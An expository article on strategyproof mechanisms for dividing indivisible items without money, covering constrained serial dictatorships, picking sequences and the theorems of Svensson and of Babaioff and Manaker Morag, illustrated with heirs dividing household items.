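# Strategyproof allocation of indivisible items: constrained serial dictatorships, the theorems that single them out, and their costs

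## Dividing items without money: the setting and the conditions

Strategyproof allocation of indivisible items is a topic in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making collective decisions when participants have private information. A group of people must share a set of indivisible objects without using money, and only each person knows her own preferences. Economists look for strategyproof rules, under which no participant can gain by misreporting her preferences. Since the 1980s they have proved that very few such rules satisfy certain further conditions.

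Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo inherit an armchair (a), a bookcase (b), a clock (c) and a desk (d). Money would make their problem easier, because whoever wanted the armchair most could take it and pay the others. For a single object, a second-price auction works well enough, as Pápai (1996) notes in *Dominant Strategy Implementation on Private Goods Domains with Indivisibilities*. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to her.

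Families often refuse to use money to divide items. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990), in *The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver*, describe how eight grandchildren divided silver heirlooms without "distasteful direct monetary payments". Each received a fixed budget of an artificial currency that could be spent only on the silver. Elsewhere the obstacle is institutional. Olson (1991), in *Dominant and Nash Strategy Mechanisms for the Assignment Problem*, gives the examples of a school administrator who assigns offices to faculty and a space agency that schedules antenna time for spacecraft. Pápai adds divisions within a company, and goods that people have always received free and cannot be made to pay for. Payment for donated organs is illegal.

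Without prices, whoever runs the division has to ask people what they want, and they may shade their answers. Olson recounts a case from Harvard in 1977, where administrators gave as many students as possible their first choice of housing, then moved on to second choices. The administrators believed that students who expected a crowd at their favourite house were listing a less popular one first. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the draft by which Harvard Business School allocated courses and found that students did manipulate it, at a significant cost in welfare. (They also found that students fared better under this manipulable draft than they would have under the standard strategyproof alternative, so honesty has a price too.)

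### Agents, items and mechanisms

In the formal model the people are *agents*, the objects are *items*, and the set of items that one agent holds is her *bundle*. An *allocation* gives every agent a bundle, possibly an empty one, and puts no item in two bundles. Some models let an allocation leave items over, and others require it to hand out everything. If the three heirs can leave items over, each of the four items can go to any one of them or to nobody, which makes 4⁴ = 256 allocations. If they must hand out everything, there are 3⁴ = 81. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, stress that a proof of impossibility for the smaller set does not carry over to the larger one, because leaving items unallocated can make a division fairer. For example, two heirs with three equally good chairs can have equal bundles only if at least one chair goes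 to neither.

A *mechanism* is a function from the agents' reported preferences to an allocation. It involves no chance, so the same reports always lead to the same allocation. In some procedures, agents bid or take turns and never state their preferences. If each agent in such a procedure has a dominant strategy, meaning a plan that is best for her whatever the others do, then a mechanism can produce the same outcome. The organiser collects the agents' preferences and carries out each agent's plan on her behalf, which makes honest reporting best for everyone. This result is called the revelation principle.

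Economists also use weaker standards, under which honesty need only be an agent's best choice given what they expect others to do. These standards require information that people rarely have. As Pápai describes it, Nash equilibrium assumes that agents know one another's preferences, and the Bayesian version assumes that they know the probabilities of those preferences. Agents with a dominant strategy need neither kind of information, which is why Pápai studies strategyproof mechanisms "however gloomy the results may be".

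### Comparing bundles

Each agent cares only about her own bundle, but even four items make 16 bundles (including the empty one), which can be ranked without ties in about 21 trillion ways. Theorists therefore restrict the preferences an agent may have, and which theorems hold depends on the restriction. Most of the theorems assume that preferences are strict (an agent is never indifferent between two different bundles) and monotone (an extra item never makes a bundle worse).

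Suppose Ada ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst. Her preferences over bundles are *additive* if she assigns each item a number and values a bundle at the sum of its items' numbers. They are *lexicographic* if she always prefers whichever of two bundles contains the best item they don't share, so she prefers a alone to b, c and d together. Lexicographic preferences are an extreme case of additive ones. The values 8, 4, 2 and 1 produce them, since each number exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones.

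At the opposite extreme, *quantity-monotonic* preferences always rank a bundle with more items above one with fewer, so the clock and desk together rank above the armchair. Bundles of equal size may be ranked in any order. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas*, proved one of the central theorems for this class. The assumption is reasonable for tickets to a season of similar games but poor for an estate that includes a house and some teaspoons.

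An agent's preferences are *responsive* if adding an item to a bundle always improves it, and exchanging one of its items for one the agent ranks higher does too, whatever else the bundle holds. Additive preferences, and therefore lexicographic ones, are responsive. The assumption excludes preferences in which the ranking of two items depends on what else the agent has. For example, if Ada ranks the bookcase above the desk but would rather have the desk once she has a chair, her preferences are not responsive.

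Two comparisons set lexicographic and quantity-monotonic preferences apart from the other two classes:

| Ada's preferences | {a} against {b, c} | {a, d} against {b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | depends on her values | depends on her values |
| Lexicographic | {a} wins | {a, d} wins |
| Quantity-monotonic | {b, c} wins | either may win |
| Responsive | either may win | either may win |

Additive and responsive preferences both allow either comparison to go either way, and the difference between them appears only across several comparisons. If Ada's preferences are additive and she prefers {a} to {b, c}, she must also prefer {a, d} to {b, c, d}, because the desk d adds the same value to both bundles. If we assume only that her preferences are responsive, she need not.

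An organiser who knows only Ada's ranking of the four items can compare some bundles using *pairwise dominance*. Bundle S dominates bundle T if each item in T can be matched to a different item in S that Ada likes at least as much. For example, {a, c} dominates {b, d} because Ada prefers a to b and c to d.

Neither {a, d} nor {b, c} dominates the other. For {a, d} to dominate, b and c would each need a different partner in {a, d} at least as good as themselves, but only a is good enough. For {b, c} to dominate, a would need a partner, and both b and c are worse than a. The ranking of the items therefore doesn't determine which bundle Ada prefers, even if her values are additive. If she values a, b, c and d at 10, 8, 6 and 1, {b, c} is worth 14 and {a, d} is worth 11. If she values them at 10, 6, 3 and 1, the ranking is the same, but {a, d} is worth 11 and {b, c} is worth 9.

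The two tests always agree when the ranking is strict. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) state in *Who Picks First?* that one bundle then dominates another exactly when the first is worth at least as much under every set of positive additive values consistent with the ranking. With four items, the ranking settles all but one of the fifteen comparisons between two-item bundles. The unsettled one compares the best and worst items with the middle two. The ranking leaves more comparisons open when bundles differ in size, because a smaller bundle can never dominate a larger one.

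### Five conditions

Write R for the list of everyone's reports (the *profile*), and fᵢ(R) for the bundle that agent i receives under it.

A mechanism is **strategyproof** if no agent can ever get a bundle she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Formally, if agent i reports truthfully in profile R, and R′ differs from R only in her report, then she does not prefer fᵢ(R′) to fᵢ(R). Taking turns is not strategyproof. Suppose Ada and Ben alternate, with Ada first, and each takes the best remaining item on their reported list. Ada's true ranking is a, b, c, d and Ben's is b, c, d, a. If both are honest, Ada takes a, Ben b, Ada c and Ben d. But Ben ranks a last, so Ada can leave it until her second turn. If she moves b to the top of her list, she takes b, Ben takes c, and she then takes a, ending with {a, b} instead of {a, c}. She prefers b to c, so by pairwise dominance she gains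 for any values that fit her ranking.

A mechanism is **neutral** if renaming the items in every report renames them in the same way in the outcome. Suppose Ada always gets the armchair, Ben the bookcase, and Cleo the clock and desk, no matter what anyone reports. Nobody can gain by lying, but the mechanism is not neutral. If all three heirs swapped the armchair and the desk in their reports, a neutral mechanism would swap them in the allocation, whereas this allocation would stay the same. Neutrality concerns only the items, so a mechanism that always lets Ada choose first can be neutral even though it favors her.

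A mechanism is **nonbossy** if no agent can change another agent's bundle by changing her report without also changing her own bundle. Formally, if R′ differs from R only in agent i's report and fᵢ(R′) = fᵢ(R), then f(R′) = f(R). In an example adapted from Babaioff and Manaker Morag, Ada gets the two items she ranks highest, Ben gets the item she ranks third, and Cleo gets the item she ranks fourth. This mechanism is neutral. It is also strategyproof, since Ada gets her two best items by telling the truth and the other agents' reports have no effect. But it is bossy, because Ada can swap the last two items in her ranking and make Ben and Cleo trade items while her own bundle stays the same. Pápai worries that an agent with such power might take a bribe for using it or resort to blackmail. With only two agents and every item allocated, a mechanism cannot be bossy, because one agent's bundle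 determines the other's.

A mechanism is **non-wasteful** if it gives every item to someone. If each of the three heirs picks one item and the fourth item goes to a charity shop, the mechanism is wasteful.

Finally, a mechanism is **Pareto efficient** if, at every profile, no other allocation is better for someone and worse for no one. When agents always want more, wasteful mechanisms fail this condition, and so do many that assign every item. Suppose Ada and Ben both rank the items a, b, c, d and pick in the order Ada, Ben, Ben, Ada. Ada gets {a, d} and Ben gets {b, c}. If Ada values the items at 10, 8, 6 and 1 and Ben values them at 10, 6, 3 and 1, both would gain by swapping bundles, with Ada going from 11 to 14 and Ben from 9 to 11. The picks alone could not have revealed this, because the two agents rank the items identically. Chernulich and Yenmez therefore also use a weaker notion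 of efficiency, which counts only improvements that can be verified by pairwise dominance. The allocation is efficient in this weaker sense.

### From voting to heirlooms

The search for strategyproof mechanisms began with elections. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting system is immune to strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for systems that don't use chance, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in 1975. If at least three outcomes are possible and voters may rank them in any way, every strategyproof system makes one voter a dictator, whose favourite outcome always wins.

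The proof assumes that voters may hold any preference over outcomes, so it does not apply directly to heirlooms. An heir who cares only about her own bundle is indifferent among all the allocations that give her that bundle, and Olson points out that she therefore lacks the single best outcome that proofs of the voting theorem rely on. This leaves open the possibility of useful strategyproof mechanisms, and *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms*, Satterthwaite's survey of the field, reports that they exist for several economically important classes of allocation problem.

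Pápai's thesis gives an example with one object and three agents in a fixed order, each of whom either wants the object or does not. If an odd number want it, the first of them in the order gets it. If an even number want it, the second of them does. An agent who wants the object but misses out could only change her report to "no", which would not get it for her, so the mechanism is strategyproof. It is also efficient, and no agent is a dictator. But when agents 1 and 2 both want the object, agent 3's report decides which of them receives it, even though agent 3 goes without either way.

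Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, introduced nonbossiness with an even more extreme case in mind, in which one agent's preferences determine which of two others receives everything. Adding nonbossiness to the other conditions again rules out most mechanisms. Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, concluded that when agents may receive several items and the outcome must be Pareto efficient, only bossy mechanisms avoid a result like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

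Babaioff and Manaker Morag prove the most general version of the result. Their theorem holds for strict preferences from any class that includes all lexicographic preferences and stays the same when the items are renamed. It states that a mechanism is strategyproof, neutral and nonbossy if and only if it is a constrained serial dictatorship, in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order and each may take only a preset number of items. Earlier theorems, including Pápai's from 2000, also assumed Pareto efficiency to reach constrained serial dictatorships.

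Each of the three conditions rules out mechanisms that the other two allow. The mechanism with Ada's list fails only nonbossiness, and the constant allocation fails only neutrality. A mechanism that gives each agent in turn the worst items left is neutral and nonbossy, but it is not strategyproof, because an agent can gain by reversing her ranking.

The extra conditions differ in strength, though summaries of this literature usually call them mild. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), for example, refer to "a set of rather mild conditions" in *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*. Neutrality is indeed a weak requirement when no one has a special claim to any item. But Babaioff and Manaker Morag call Pareto efficiency "a very strong requirement", and the main advance of their theorem is to remove it. Thomson (2014) argues in *Non-bossiness* that the chief merit of nonbossiness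 is technical help in proving theorems.

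## How a constrained serial dictatorship works and why misreporting never helps

In a constrained serial dictatorship, an organiser chooses an order of the agents and a quota for each of them before anyone reports anything. A quota is the maximum number of items an agent may take, and the quotas may not add up to more than m, the number of items. The organiser then goes down the order and gives each agent her favourite among the bundles of remaining items that fit her quota. Any items left after the last agent go to nobody.

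Suppose the estate that Ada, Ben and Cleo are dividing also contains an easel (e) and a footstool (f), which makes six items. The order is Ada, Ben, Cleo, and their quotas are 1, 2 and 3.

| Agent | Quota | Ranking, best first | Items left at her or his turn | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | b, a, d, c, f, e | a, b, c, d, e, f | {b} |
| Ben | 2 | b, d, a, e, c, f | a, c, d, e, f | {a, d} |
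| Cleo | 3 | a, d, b, c, e, f | c, e, f | {c, e, f} |

Cleo gets three items, but they are the three she likes least. Her report has no effect, because the quotas add up to six and she receives whatever the others leave. If her quota were 2, she would take the clock and the easel, and nobody would get the footstool. When agents always want more items, the mechanism is therefore non-wasteful exactly when the quotas add up to m.

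Here the organiser needs only a ranking of the items because the heirs' preferences are responsive, so an heir's favourite pair is the two remaining items she ranks highest. If Ben were instead a painter who had little use for the easel or the footstool alone but wanted the two together more than any other pair, he would have to report how he ranks bundles, and the organiser would give him {e, f}. The arguments below also cover this case.

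### Three short proofs

An agent's *menu* is the set of bundles she could get by changing her own report while everyone else's reports stay the same. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each agent her favourite bundle on her menu.

In a constrained serial dictatorship, Ben's report doesn't affect his quota or which items the agents before him take. His menu is therefore every bundle of at most two remaining items, whatever he reports, and an honest report gets him the one he likes best. The same holds for every other agent, so the mechanism is **strategyproof**.

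When the organiser collects only rankings of items, honesty is best in an even stronger sense. Chernulich and Yenmez point out that an agent's top-ranked remaining items, up to her quota, pairwise dominate every other bundle of that size she could obtain, so she need not know how much she values each item.

Agents can't gain by lying together, either. Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, call a mechanism group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. Take any coalition whose members are all at least as well off after lying, and look at the member who comes first in the order. The agents before her have not changed their reports, so her menu is the same as before, and with strict preferences only her old bundle is as good as her old bundle. She therefore leaves the same items as before.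 The next member of the coalition then faces an unchanged menu too, and so on down the order, so nobody in the coalition has gained. (This assumes that the members can't trade items afterwards.)

The mechanism is **nonbossy**. If Ada changes her report but still gets the bookcase, the agents after her face the same items with the same quotas, so their bundles don't change either.

This argument would fail if the order could depend on how an agent ranks the items. In an example from Hosseini and Larson, agent 1 takes two of four items and agents 2 and 3 then take one each. Agent 2 chooses before agent 3 if agent 1 reports the ranking a, b, c, d, and after agent 3 otherwise. Suppose all three rank the items a, b, c, d. Agent 1 gets {a, b} whether she reports honestly or reports b, a, c, d, but the false report moves item c from agent 2 to agent 3.

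Suppose instead that the order depends on what agent 1 takes. Agent 2 might choose next if agent 1 takes the armchair, and agent 3 if she doesn't. This mechanism is a *sequential dictatorship*. It is nonbossy, because agent 1 can change the order only by changing her own bundle, but it isn't neutral, because the order depends on who gets one particular item, the armchair.

A constrained serial dictatorship is **neutral** because its rules don't depend on which item is which. If all the heirs swap the bookcase and the clock in their reports, Ada's favourite is now the clock, and she takes it. The items she leaves are the same as before with the two names swapped, so Ben's choice and then Cleo's change in the same way. The same reasoning applies to each agent in turn, however many there are.

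Neutrality depends on the assumption that preferences are strict. Suppose all three heirs are indifferent among the six items. Swapping the names of any two items then changes nobody's report, so a neutral mechanism must produce an allocation that stays the same when those items change places. Chernulich and Yenmez show that this is possible only if one agent gets everything or nobody gets anything. An organiser who wants to divide the items needs a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, and that rule will favour some items over others.

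### Running it live

The organiser doesn't have to collect reports, because the heirs can walk through the house one after another and each take their quota of items. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair*, call this property "elicitation-free" and consider it a major advantage, since collecting full preferences is often cumbersome or intrusive. If Ada's preferences could take any form, a complete report would have to rank 64 bundles, but when she chooses in person she only compares six single items. Ben then chooses among the ten possible pairs from the five items left, and Cleo takes what remains.

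The live version also makes it easy to see why honesty is best. Ben sees his whole menu and gets only one turn, so he has no reason to consider what Cleo wants.

### How many there are

If all m items must be allocated, then for each order of the n agents there are C(n + m − 1, n − 1) possible lists of quotas. Each list corresponds to one way of placing n − 1 dividers in a row with the m items. The first quota is the number of items before the first divider, the second is the number between the first two dividers, and so on. The row has n + m − 1 places, and choosing which n − 1 of them hold dividers determines the list.

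With three agents and six items, there are C(8, 2) = 28 possible quota lists for each order of agents, or 84 if the organiser may leave items unallocated. With five agents and seventeen items, there are 5,985 for each order, and choosing a good one is a separate problem.

The three heirs can stand in six orders, which makes 6 × 28 = 168 combinations of order and quotas. Some of these are the same mechanism, because an agent with a quota of zero can stand anywhere in the order without affecting the outcome. Babaioff and Manaker Morag avoid counting such mechanisms more than once by putting these agents last, in a fixed order. That leaves 93 mechanisms. In 3 of them one heir gets everything, in 30 two heirs share the items, and in 60 all three get something.

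If each heir reports a ranking of the six items, there are 720³, or about 373 million, profiles of reports. A mechanism that hands out every item can assign any of 3⁶ = 729 allocations to each profile, so there are about 729 to the power of 373 million such mechanisms. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem implies that when preferences are lexicographic, only the 93 constrained serial dictatorships among these are strategyproof, neutral and nonbossy.

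### Why an agent's turns must be consecutive

A constrained serial dictatorship can also be described as a *picking sequence*, a fixed list of turns in which one agent takes one item per turn. The mechanism in the table is ABBCCC, where each letter is an heir's initial. A sequence is *interleaved* if some agent's turns are separated by someone else's, as in ABAB. An agent with several turns in a row can still choose any bundle of that many remaining items, because nobody else picks between her turns.

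In the earlier ABAB example, Ada ranks the items a, b, c, d and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a. *Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, by Aziz, Bouveret and Lang, also uses this example. Ada gets {a, c} if she reports honestly and {a, b} if she lies. Her menu contains every pair except {b, c}, which she can't get because Ben takes one of those two items at his first turn. So {a, b} is on her menu, but she gets it only by lying. Under AABB all six pairs are on her menu, and an honest report gets her {a, b}.

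The same problem arises in every interleaved sequence. In *Manipulating picking sequences*, Bouveret and Lang treat it as clear that a picking sequence is strategyproof only if each agent takes all her turns consecutively. Chernulich and Yenmez state a stronger lemma. For every interleaved sequence, there is a profile at which some agent can misreport and get a bundle that pairwise dominates the one she gets by reporting honestly.

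The four-item example can be extended to prove the lemma. Suppose Ada picks at turns p and q, with k turns by other agents in between. Let every agent rank the same p − 1 items first, in the same order, so that these items are gone before turn p. Call two of the remaining items x and y, and the others w₁, w₂ and so on. Among the remaining items, Ada ranks x first, then y, then the w's in order. Everyone else ranks y first, then the w's in order, then x.

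- If Ada is honest, she takes x at turn p. The next agent takes y, and the other agents who pick before turn q take the first k − 1 of the w's. Ada gets wₖ at turn q.
- If Ada moves y above x in her report, she takes y at turn p. The other agents take w₁ to wₖ, since none of them wants x, and Ada gets x at turn q.

In both cases x, y and w₁ to wₖ have been taken by the end of turn q, so the remaining turns go the same way. Ada's lie gets her y instead of wₖ, and she prefers y. In the ABAB example, k is 1, x is the armchair, y is the bookcase, and w₁ is the clock.

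Three agents and six items allow 729 picking sequences. In 93 of them, the mechanisms counted above, each agent's turns are consecutive. The lemma implies that agents can manipulate the other 636. Hosseini and Larson had earlier proved that no interleaved mechanism can be strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient (compared with allocations that hand out equally many items). For fixed picking sequences the lemma is stronger, because it rules out strategyproofness without assuming the other two conditions.

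A successful manipulation can require a lot of planning. Bouveret and Lang give an example in which A and B alternate over twelve items, numbered in A's order of preference. B ranks them 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 10, 8, 11, 1, 9, 7, 12. If A picks honestly, she gets items 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. Her best strategy is to pick 2, 5, 4, 8, 1 and 7, in that order, which gets her item 5 instead of item 9. She leaves her favourite item until her fifth turn because B won't pick it before then.

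To plan this, A has to know B's ranking. With two agents, a fast algorithm then finds her best sequence of picks, which is the same for all additive values that fit her ranking. With more agents, Aziz and colleagues report that finding the best manipulation is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This protects the mechanism less than it may seem to, because a fast algorithm can still determine whether an agent has a lie that benefits her under all values consistent with her ranking. In a constrained serial dictatorship, knowing the other agents' rankings does not help her.

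### The plain serial dictatorship

In a plain serial dictatorship there are no quotas, so each agent takes whatever she wants from the remaining items. If agents always want more, the first agent takes everything, which is the same as a constrained serial dictatorship in which she has a quota of m and everyone else has a quota of zero. It is strategyproof for the same reason as the others. It is also Pareto efficient, since any other allocation would take something away from the first agent, but few families would accept it.

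The name causes some confusion because many authors also use "serial dictatorship" for problems in which each agent receives exactly one item. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017), for example, describes it as a method usually found in such markets and explains that it is strategyproof because each agent has only one chance to choose. The same reason applies when agents take several items in their one turn. A serial dictatorship in which everyone receives one item is a constrained serial dictatorship with all quotas equal to one.

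## One item each: the theorem and its proof

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each receive one item from the armchair (a), bookcase (b), clock (c) and desk (d), and the remaining item goes to charity. The heirs no longer have to compare bundles, so a ranking of the four items fully describes an heir's preferences. Each heir has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24³ = 13,824 profiles. A mechanism can choose any of 24 allocations at each profile, so there are 24 to the power of 13,824 possible mechanisms. Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that a mechanism of this kind is strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. Only six of the possible mechanisms are serial dictatorships, one for each order of the heirs.

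Svensson assumes strict rankings and lets agents report any ranking. There may be more items than agents, but every agent must receive exactly one, as Feng and Coreno (2024) explain in *Breaking Ties among Equals*. Svensson does not assume that the mechanism assigns the popular items and leaves the unpopular ones unassigned, so the proof has to rule out, for example, a mechanism that always leaves everybody's favourite item unassigned.

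As the previous section explained, serial dictatorships meet the three conditions. The proof of the converse follows Feng and Coreno's outline of Svensson's argument. Neutrality gives a single order of the agents for all profiles where everyone reports the same ranking, and the other two conditions imply that this order also applies at every other profile.

### Monotonicity

Suppose Ben gets the clock and then revises his report. He may reorder the items above the clock or those below it, and he may move items from above it to below it, but he may not move any item from below it to above it. A mechanism is *monotonic* if revisions of this sort, by any number of agents at once, never change the allocation. Formally, if for every agent i, every item that R′ᵢ places above fᵢ(R) was already above it in Rᵢ, then f(R′) = f(R).

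Every strategyproof and nonbossy mechanism is monotonic. Mackin and Xia (2015) write out the proof in *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains*, changing one report at a time. Suppose that only Ben revises his report, in the permitted way, and that he now gets some other item y instead of the clock.

- If his old report ranks y above the clock, then an agent whose true ranking is the old one would gain by submitting the new one.
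- If his old report ranks y below the clock, then so does his new report, because nothing has moved up past the clock. An agent whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one, which gets him the clock.

Strategyproofness rules out both cases, so Ben keeps the clock. Since his item hasn't changed, nonbossiness implies that nobody else's has either. Cleo revises her report next. She still holds the item she held at the start, so the same argument applies to her, and then to each remaining agent. After the last agent's revision, the profile is R′ and the allocation is still f(R).

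Conversely, every monotonic mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy. Suppose a monotonic mechanism gave Ben x if he were honest and y, which he prefers, if he lied. Consider a third report that ranks y first and x second. If Ben switches to it from his honest report, he must still get x, because the only item now above x was already above it. If he switches to it from the lie, he must still get y, because nothing is above y. He can't get both, so the mechanism is strategyproof. Now suppose two reports both get Ben x. Switching from either one to a report with x at the top leaves the whole allocation unchanged, so the two allocations must have been the same, and the mechanism is nonbossy.

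The same comparison shows that no coalition can benefit from lying together. Here every member uses such a report at once, ranking first the item she would get from the joint lie and second the item she gets by reporting honestly. So when each agent receives one item, a mechanism is group-strategyproof if and only if it is monotonic, and also if and only if it is both strategyproof and nonbossy.

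This equivalence depends on each agent receiving only one item. Chernulich and Yenmez use a similar condition for several items, under which the allocation stays the same if the items each agent receives only rise in her ranking. Round robin satisfies this condition but is not strategyproof.

### When everyone agrees

A profile is unanimous when all the agents report the same ranking. Suppose the heirs all report a, b, c, d, and the mechanism gives a to Ada, d to Ben and c to Cleo, leaving b for the charity. Everyone prefers the bookcase to the clock, so the allocation looks foolish, but none of the three conditions directly forbids it.

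Now suppose all three heirs swap b and c in their reports, making the common ranking a, c, b, d. The swap moves Cleo's item up. Ada still has nothing ranked above her armchair, and Ben still has a, b and c above his desk. By monotonicity, the allocation stays the same, so Cleo keeps the clock. But the new profile is the old one with the names of b and c exchanged, so by neutrality Cleo must get the bookcase, which is a contradiction.

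The same contradiction arises whenever a leftover item is directly above an assigned one in the common ranking. The argument needs the two to be adjacent because, if another agent's item were between them, the swap could move something from below her item to above it, and monotonicity would no longer apply. So the item directly above any assigned item must also be assigned, and so must every item above that. With n agents, the mechanism therefore assigns the n items that everybody likes best.

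Neutrality also keeps the order of the agents the same at every unanimous profile. Suppose that when all three heirs report a, b, c, d, Ada gets a, Ben gets b and Cleo gets c. Every other unanimous profile is this one with the items renamed, so Ada gets the top item, Ben the second and Cleo the third at all 24 unanimous profiles. In general, we can number the agents so that agent k receives the kth item in every common ranking.

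### From agreement to any profile

Suppose the heirs' real rankings are b, a, c, d for Ada, b, c, a, d for Ben, and c, b, a, d for Cleo. In the serial dictatorship where Ada chooses first, Ben second and Cleo third, Ada takes the bookcase. Ben takes the clock because the bookcase is gone, and Cleo takes the armchair over the desk.

To show that our unknown mechanism does the same, write down the items in the order in which the heirs took them, followed by the leftover desk. This gives the ranking b, c, a, d. If all three heirs reported it, the mechanism would give Ada b, Ben c and Cleo a, since they receive the top three items in that order at every unanimous profile. Then replace the common ranking with the heirs' real ones:

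| Heir | Real ranking | Item | Items above it in the common ranking | Items above it in the real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | b, a, c, d | b | none | none |
| Ben | b, c, a, d | c | b | b |
| Cleo | c, b, a, d | a | b, c | c, b |

No heir has moved an item from below her own to above it, so by monotonicity the mechanism also gives b, c and a at the real profile.

Now take any profile. Let x₁ be agent 1's favourite item, x₂ agent 2's favourite among the rest, and so on up to xₙ. Consider a common ranking that begins x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and continues with the leftover items in any order. At the unanimous profile with this ranking, agent k gets xₖ. Any item above xₖ in her real ranking is one of x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, since otherwise she would have chosen it instead of xₖ, so it is also above xₖ in the common ranking. By monotonicity, the mechanism gives the same allocation at the real profile, so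 it is the serial dictatorship in which the agents choose in the order 1, 2, …, n.

The proof uses neutrality only to compare one unanimous profile with another. Feng and Coreno report that a 2026 theorem by Sen and Singh assumes only this weaker form of neutrality. Sen and Singh also require that, when there are more items than agents, nobody prefers a leftover item to her own. They identify the sets of permissible rankings for which only serial dictatorships satisfy these conditions together with strategyproofness and nonbossiness. If agents may report any ranking, the requirement about leftovers is redundant, because the swap of b and c above already rules out violations of it when all agents report the same ranking.

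Neutrality can't be dropped entirely, though. Pycia and Ünver's *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources* constructs all the group-strategyproof and efficient mechanisms for assigning one item to each agent. Serial dictatorships are a small part of this class, which also includes mechanisms in which agents trade.

### Efficiency without assuming it

Every mechanism that meets Svensson's three conditions is a serial dictatorship and therefore Pareto efficient, although efficiency isn't one of the conditions. Ada, who picks first, gets her favourite item, so any change that doesn't hurt her must leave it with her. Ben, who picks second, gets his favourite of the rest, so he must keep his too. The same argument applies to everyone after them, so any change hurts someone.

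The conditions also imply efficiency directly, without first showing that the mechanism is a serial dictatorship. Mackin and Xia prove this by renaming items, in a setting where each agent receives one item from each of several categories, such as a discussion topic and a date for a seminar. When each agent receives only one item, a version of their argument runs as follows. Suppose the mechanism chooses an allocation x at some profile, and another allocation y would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

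Let every agent change her report so that her item in y comes first and her item in x comes second (or just first, if the two are the same). The only item now above her item in x is one she already preferred to it, so by monotonicity the mechanism still chooses x. Call this profile Q.

If every agent in the original profile moves her item in x to the top, the mechanism still chooses x. We then rename the items so that each agent's item in x takes the name of her item in y. Every agent now ranks her item in y first, and by neutrality the mechanism chooses y. By monotonicity, the agents can reorder the items below the top one without changing the outcome, and this lets them reach Q. So the mechanism chooses y at Q, where it was supposed to choose x.

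The argument relies on renaming the items to turn any allocation into any other. This is possible when everyone has exactly one item, but no renaming can turn a bundle of one item into a bundle of two. So Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem for several items includes inefficient mechanisms.

### Replacing nonbossiness with a rule for ties

Suppose a fourth heir, Dora, joins the other three, and each heir gets one of four items. Ada always chooses first and Ben second. Cleo chooses before Dora if Ada and Ben submit identical rankings, and after her otherwise. Nobody can affect her own place in the order, so the mechanism is strategyproof. Renaming the items doesn't change whether two rankings are identical, so the mechanism is neutral. It is also Pareto efficient, because its outcome is always that of some serial dictatorship. But if all four heirs rank the items a, b, c, d, Ben can swap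 c and d in his report, still get the bookcase, and move the clock from Cleo to Dora, so the mechanism is bossy. According to Feng and Coreno, Svensson's paper contains another strategyproof, neutral, efficient and bossy mechanism.

The theorem therefore needs nonbossiness or a substitute for it, and Feng and Coreno propose *fair treatment of equals*. If two agents submit the same ranking, they can't both have the item they prefer, so every mechanism has to favour one of them. Fair treatment of equals requires the mechanism to favour the same one of the two, whatever ranking they share and whatever the other agents report. The mechanism with Dora fails this condition because, when Cleo and Dora submit the same ranking, which of them does better depends on what Ada and Ben report.

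Feng and Coreno prove that serial dictatorships are the only strategyproof mechanisms that treat equals fairly in this sense and never leave unassigned an item that someone prefers to her own. Their proof doesn't need monotonicity. The tie condition puts the agents in a single order of priority, which we can read off any unanimous profile. Suppose Ada comes first and her favourite item is the armchair. Somebody must have the armchair, since otherwise Ada would prefer an unassigned item to her own. Suppose Ben has it and replaces his report with a copy of Ada's. He must still get the armchair, because otherwise he would gain by submitting his old report if Ada's ranking were his true one. But then Ada and Ben report the same ranking and Ben has the better item, which contradicts Ada's priority. So Ada always gets her favourite. The same argument applies to the second agent and the items Ada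 leaves, and so on.

The tie condition puts the agents in a fixed order, but it applies only when two agents submit the same report, so it assumes less of what the theorem proves than it first seems to. With three agents and six items, that happens at about one profile in 240, and the share falls towards zero as the number of items grows. Strategyproofness extends the order to all the other profiles. Feng and Coreno say that whether the condition is fair depends on where the order comes from. Seniority, waiting time or a lottery held in advance might justify it, but without such a reason the condition requires only consistency.

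The requirement about leftover items is necessary here, unlike in Svensson's theorem. A serial dictatorship that never assigns the armchair is strategyproof, nonbossy and treats equals fairly. Svensson's theorem excludes it by requiring neutrality, which the mechanism violates by treating one item differently from the others.

### When agents may decline

The theorem fails if people may prefer to take nothing, as an heir with no room for a desk might. Suppose Ada chooses first and may decline. If she takes an item, Ben chooses next and then Cleo. If she declines, Cleo chooses before Ben. This rule is a sequential dictatorship, so it is strategyproof and nonbossy. It is also neutral, because the order depends only on whether Ada takes an item, not on which one.

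The proof fails because unanimous profiles no longer contain enough information. If everyone has the same preferences and Ada finds no item worth having, nobody else wants one either, so it makes no difference who comes next. The argument starts from unanimous profiles, so it doesn't cover profiles where Ada declines and Ben and Cleo compete for the same item.

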